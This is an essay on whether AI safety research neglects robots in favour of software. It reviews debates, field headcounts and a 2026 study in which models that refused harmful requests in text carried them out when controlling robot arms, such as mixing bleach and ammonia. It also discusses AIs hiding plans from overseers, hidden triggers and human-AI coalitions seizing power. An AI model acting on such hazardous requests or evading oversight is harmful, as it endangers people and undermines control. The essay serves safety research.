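When another researcher urged AI safety to move beyond a single-AGI paradigm, Rohin Shah replied that the field had never had one, and that people had long been discussing outcomes with several powerful AIs. He defined alignment as making sure that your own AI system isn't working against you. He argued that other problems might be more important, and that people could work on those without changing what alignment researchers do. Similarly, someone who decides that engineered diseases are a greater danger than AI should go into biosecurity, and needn't announce a new paradigm of "emerging technologies".

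The other researcher withdrew the suggestion that everyone shared one paradigm, but still objected that you may be confident that one system isn't working against you without being confident about a thousand copies of it working together. Testing the thousand copies would then be part of alignment even on Shah's definition.

Shah is right about what people discussed. Bostrom listed networks and organisations among the paths to superintelligence, and Critch's production web contains no single dominant AI. But few people appear to have worked on such threats. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, only 11 of them at organisations it categorised under multi-agent alignment. It had no category for robots.

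That count is rough because it relies on team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork. It lists ten people at one centre, for example, but a member of that centre has put the number at about 18. It also puts each organisation in a single category, so it would miss a robot team inside a large laboratory, and it leaves out the many engineers who work on conventional robot safety. Even so, errors of this size couldn't make a balanced field look focused on software.

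Another reply is that much of the safety work applies to any agent. An AI that hides its plans from its overseers poses much the same problem whether it controls a bank account or a robot arm. Shah and colleagues rely on methods that sound equally general, such as using AI to help people supervise AI, monitoring what systems do and restricting what they can access. Some of the better evidence for this reply comes from critics at the Physical AI Safety Institute, whose founders examined the internals of robot models. They found that concepts learned from language and images survived retraining for movement and were associated with the robots' behavior. Some tools for reading and steering language models may therefore work on robots too.

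Lê Nguyên Hoang sees a bias toward robots instead. In *A rant against robots*, written around 2020, he complains that most people, including some leading academics, think of robots when they hear "AI", and that this misleads them. People who imagine a robot say you can just unplug it, but nobody can easily unplug Google's search engine, or Bitcoin, which its designer built so that no small group could stop it. A robot also speaks slowly enough for people to follow, whereas YouTube's algorithm was making millions of recommendations a minute, far more than humans could check. Hoang also thought a program that could get a 3D printer to make killer drones would be much more dangerous than any of the drones.

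One reader replied that human intelligence may have grown out of learning to control a body, so giving an AI senses and limbs could be the easier way to make it intelligent. Hoang doubted that a body had much to do with modelling the world and planning. The success of language models since then supports Hoang's view, although it doesn't show that a body wouldn't help.

Hoang's advice is now weaker where it depends on the state of robotics. He wrote that robots "just aren't here" and that self-driving cars had yet to reach the market. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers, and the Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building robot models and humanoids. A fleet run by one program would also be as hard to unplug as a search engine. Still, if people instinctively picture a robot, the field may have begun focusing on software partly to correct that instinct.

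### Sorting threats by who is behind them

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the usual distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to carry out a task independently, and its behavior after that may look the same as if it had thought of the task itself.

Ngo argues that the technical work also overlaps. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its users as to monitor its AI, and checking whether an AI will turn against its owners at some chosen moment is similar to checking whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it.

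Ngo thinks it matters more who is acting and on what scale. Releasing powerful models to everyone looks reckless if the danger is terrorists making bioweapons, but if the danger is governments making them, an open release might help everybody else defend themselves, since the governments will have the models anyway. A misaligned AI on a rented server in the Bahamas is likewise a very different threat from the same AI deployed throughout an army. Ngo therefore suggests planning for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, without always asking which members are in charge.

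Treating a coalition of people and machines as the threat suits the danger of a coup with military robots, where it makes little difference whether the general or the software had the idea. It also makes the debate over whether to focus on software or robots less important, because a coalition will use whatever it can get. But it leaves out harms that nobody intends, such as 10,000 household robots failing on the same day or firms competing until they use up the drinking water. Someone also eventually has to work out who is in charge, because a court can imprison a general, whereas software would have to be retrained.

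### Telling a bias from a priority

Both sides can produce respectable reasons, so it helps to look at how the field has behaved. A priority should differ from a bias in at least three ways:

- People stated the reasons for it before the evidence came in.
- Attention moves when the evidence does.
- The conclusion survives a change of substrate or body, wherever the reasons still apply.

The focus on software does well on the first test, because Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Bostrom set out the advantages of digital minds in 2014, years before any program could do a day of human work. The belief that language models in particular would reach superintelligence first has a weaker record. The researchers who told interviewers this in 2024 had already seen GPT-4, so they were partly describing the present. The critics' record is also mixed. Drexler published his services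 model before large language models succeeded, and later conceded that they had weakened part of it.

On the second test, the field has already made one large change, which suggests that it can respond to evidence. Abstract theories of ideal agents were once central to AI safety, but the 2025 count included only about eight people at active organisations devoted to them. Most of the others now study systems that exist.

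Its response to robots has been slower. Companies began spending billions of dollars on robot foundation models in late 2023. The Physical AI Safety Institute started in mid-2026 with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Convergent Robotics followed within months. By then, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson had helped to organise the first workshop on safe physical AI at IJCAI, a major AI conference. Another new workshop was due at the Conference on Robot Learning in November. Its call for papers, Haon (2026), *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, listed a speaker who leads work on robot safety at Google DeepMind.

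So attention is shifting to robot safety, about three years after investors turned to robots. That isn't necessarily too late, since few of these robots have reached homes. But the existence of two small groups shows only that their founders and a funder changed their minds. Better evidence of a wider shift would be large laboratories and established funders moving people and money into robot safety as robots improve. The Institute says that dedicated funding for the safety of robot foundation models "rounds to zero".

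The third test is whether researchers treat like cases alike. If someone fears a trained program because people can copy it and run it at high speed, they should also fear a brain emulation with the same abilities, as Shulman and Bostrom did. The same reasoning gives little cause to fear a dish of neurons that nobody can copy. Robots are a mixed case, because a robot's program can spread in minutes but its body can't. So far, the focus on software looks like the result of a consistent argument rather than a prejudice about silicon.

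If researchers defend the field's focus on software by arguing that its work applies to any agent, then a safeguard developed for a chatbot should also work when the chatbot controls robotic arms.

### The same models with arms

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven leading models five harmful requests, first in text and then as instructions to a two-armed robot, so that only the models' means of acting changed. One request was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. Another was to pour containers labelled ammonia and bleach into the same cup, which would produce a toxic gas.

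| What the model was doing | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Answering in text | 73% |
| Writing a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moving a simulated robot's grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Moving a real robot's grippers (six models) | 18% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Poor vision can't fully explain the drop, because naming the objects for the models made no difference. Being told that they controlled a robot can't fully explain it either. Refusals rose to 84% when the researchers told the models this in text and asked for a plan, and fell when the models had to act.

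The experiment is limited because it used one wording for each of five tasks and had an AI model judge the simulated trials. The task of stabbing a doll, which hurts nobody, drew the most refusals on the real robot, although both Claude models had agreed to it every time in text. Giving a model a body therefore makes the effects of safety training hard to predict, which may be worse for anyone who has to approve the robot than if the training simply got weaker.

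The gap may have more to do with whether a system acts than with whether it has a body. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training models to refuse also fails for software agents that move money or delete records. Refusal suits a chatbot because the harm is in the words, but the harm from an agent depends on whether the user gave it the authority to act, which the text may not reveal. The paper proposes giving each agent only the authority it needs and enforcing the limits outside the model.

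If that is right, people working on software agents will have to solve part of the robots' problem anyway. But permissions wouldn't solve all of it. A kitchen robot has to be allowed to handle cans and use the burner, and it can't learn from a rule about authority that a particular can might explode.

It also matters whether one expects a model's trained behaviour or the training methods to carry over to robots. Sun and colleagues measured whether the behaviour carries over with no further help, and mostly it didn't. They didn't measure whether the methods carry over, which would mean applying the same kind of training to examples from robots. *HazardArena* (2026) tries two adaptations of this kind: a second model that checks the scene while the robot works, and extra training on demonstrations of refusal. Safeguards could fail on robots today even if researchers already know most of what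 they need to fix them.

### Where the next researcher should go

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose software poses a risk of 10, on some agreed scale, and 1,000 people are working on it. Robots pose a risk of 2, and 20 people are working on them. Early researchers usually pick the most useful problems, so each new one adds less than the last. A simple way to allow for this is

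value of one more researcher = risk / people already working on it

This assumes that each doubling of the workforce does about the same amount of good. The value is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 for software and 2 / 20 = 0.1 for robots. The next researcher would therefore do ten times as much good working on robots, even though the risk from software is five times as large.

Both sides of the argument about bias can therefore be right, because software can deserve most of the field's attention even if the next person would add more value by working on robots. That advantage disappears once 200 people work on robots, when the value of one more person falls to 2 / 200 = 0.01, the same as for software. On these numbers, the field should find 180 more people to work on robots but shouldn't reorganise itself around robots.

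The calculation so far assumes that software research does not reduce the risk from robots. If it already reduces that risk, only the rest is left for specialists.

| Share of robot risk that software research covers | Risk left | Value of one more robot researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.005 |

At 95%, the value of another robot researcher falls to half that of another software researcher, and the choice reverses. The two are equal at 90%. (Crediting software researchers with the help they give to robots would lower that to about 88%.)

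If hardware made robot research five times slower, the first row would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, which still favours robots. The result is more sensitive to the count of 20 people. Engineers have studied robot safety for decades, and if 180 of them were already doing relevant work, the advantage would disappear. The Physical AI Safety Institute replies that these engineers study almost entirely machines that do one narrow task, for example how to stop a factory arm from hitting people nearby. Whether to count them depends on how well their research transfers from old robots to new ones.

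The disagreement is about how far safeguards transfer. The Institute expects much of the work on language models not to carry over, while Shah and colleagues expect their general approach to hold. The results from Sun and colleagues are evidence against the assumption that coverage was already close to 95%, since the models refused only about a quarter as often on the real robot as in text. But a refusal rate doesn't measure the share of risk covered, and it might recover quickly once developers trained their models on robots' mistakes.

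Researchers could test whether safety training carries over by giving the same models a modest amount of it on one robot, then testing them on a different robot with hazards they had never encountered. If the models again refused as often as they do in text, a small team could adapt the field's existing methods. If every new machine and every new hazard needed its own training, 20 people would be far too few.
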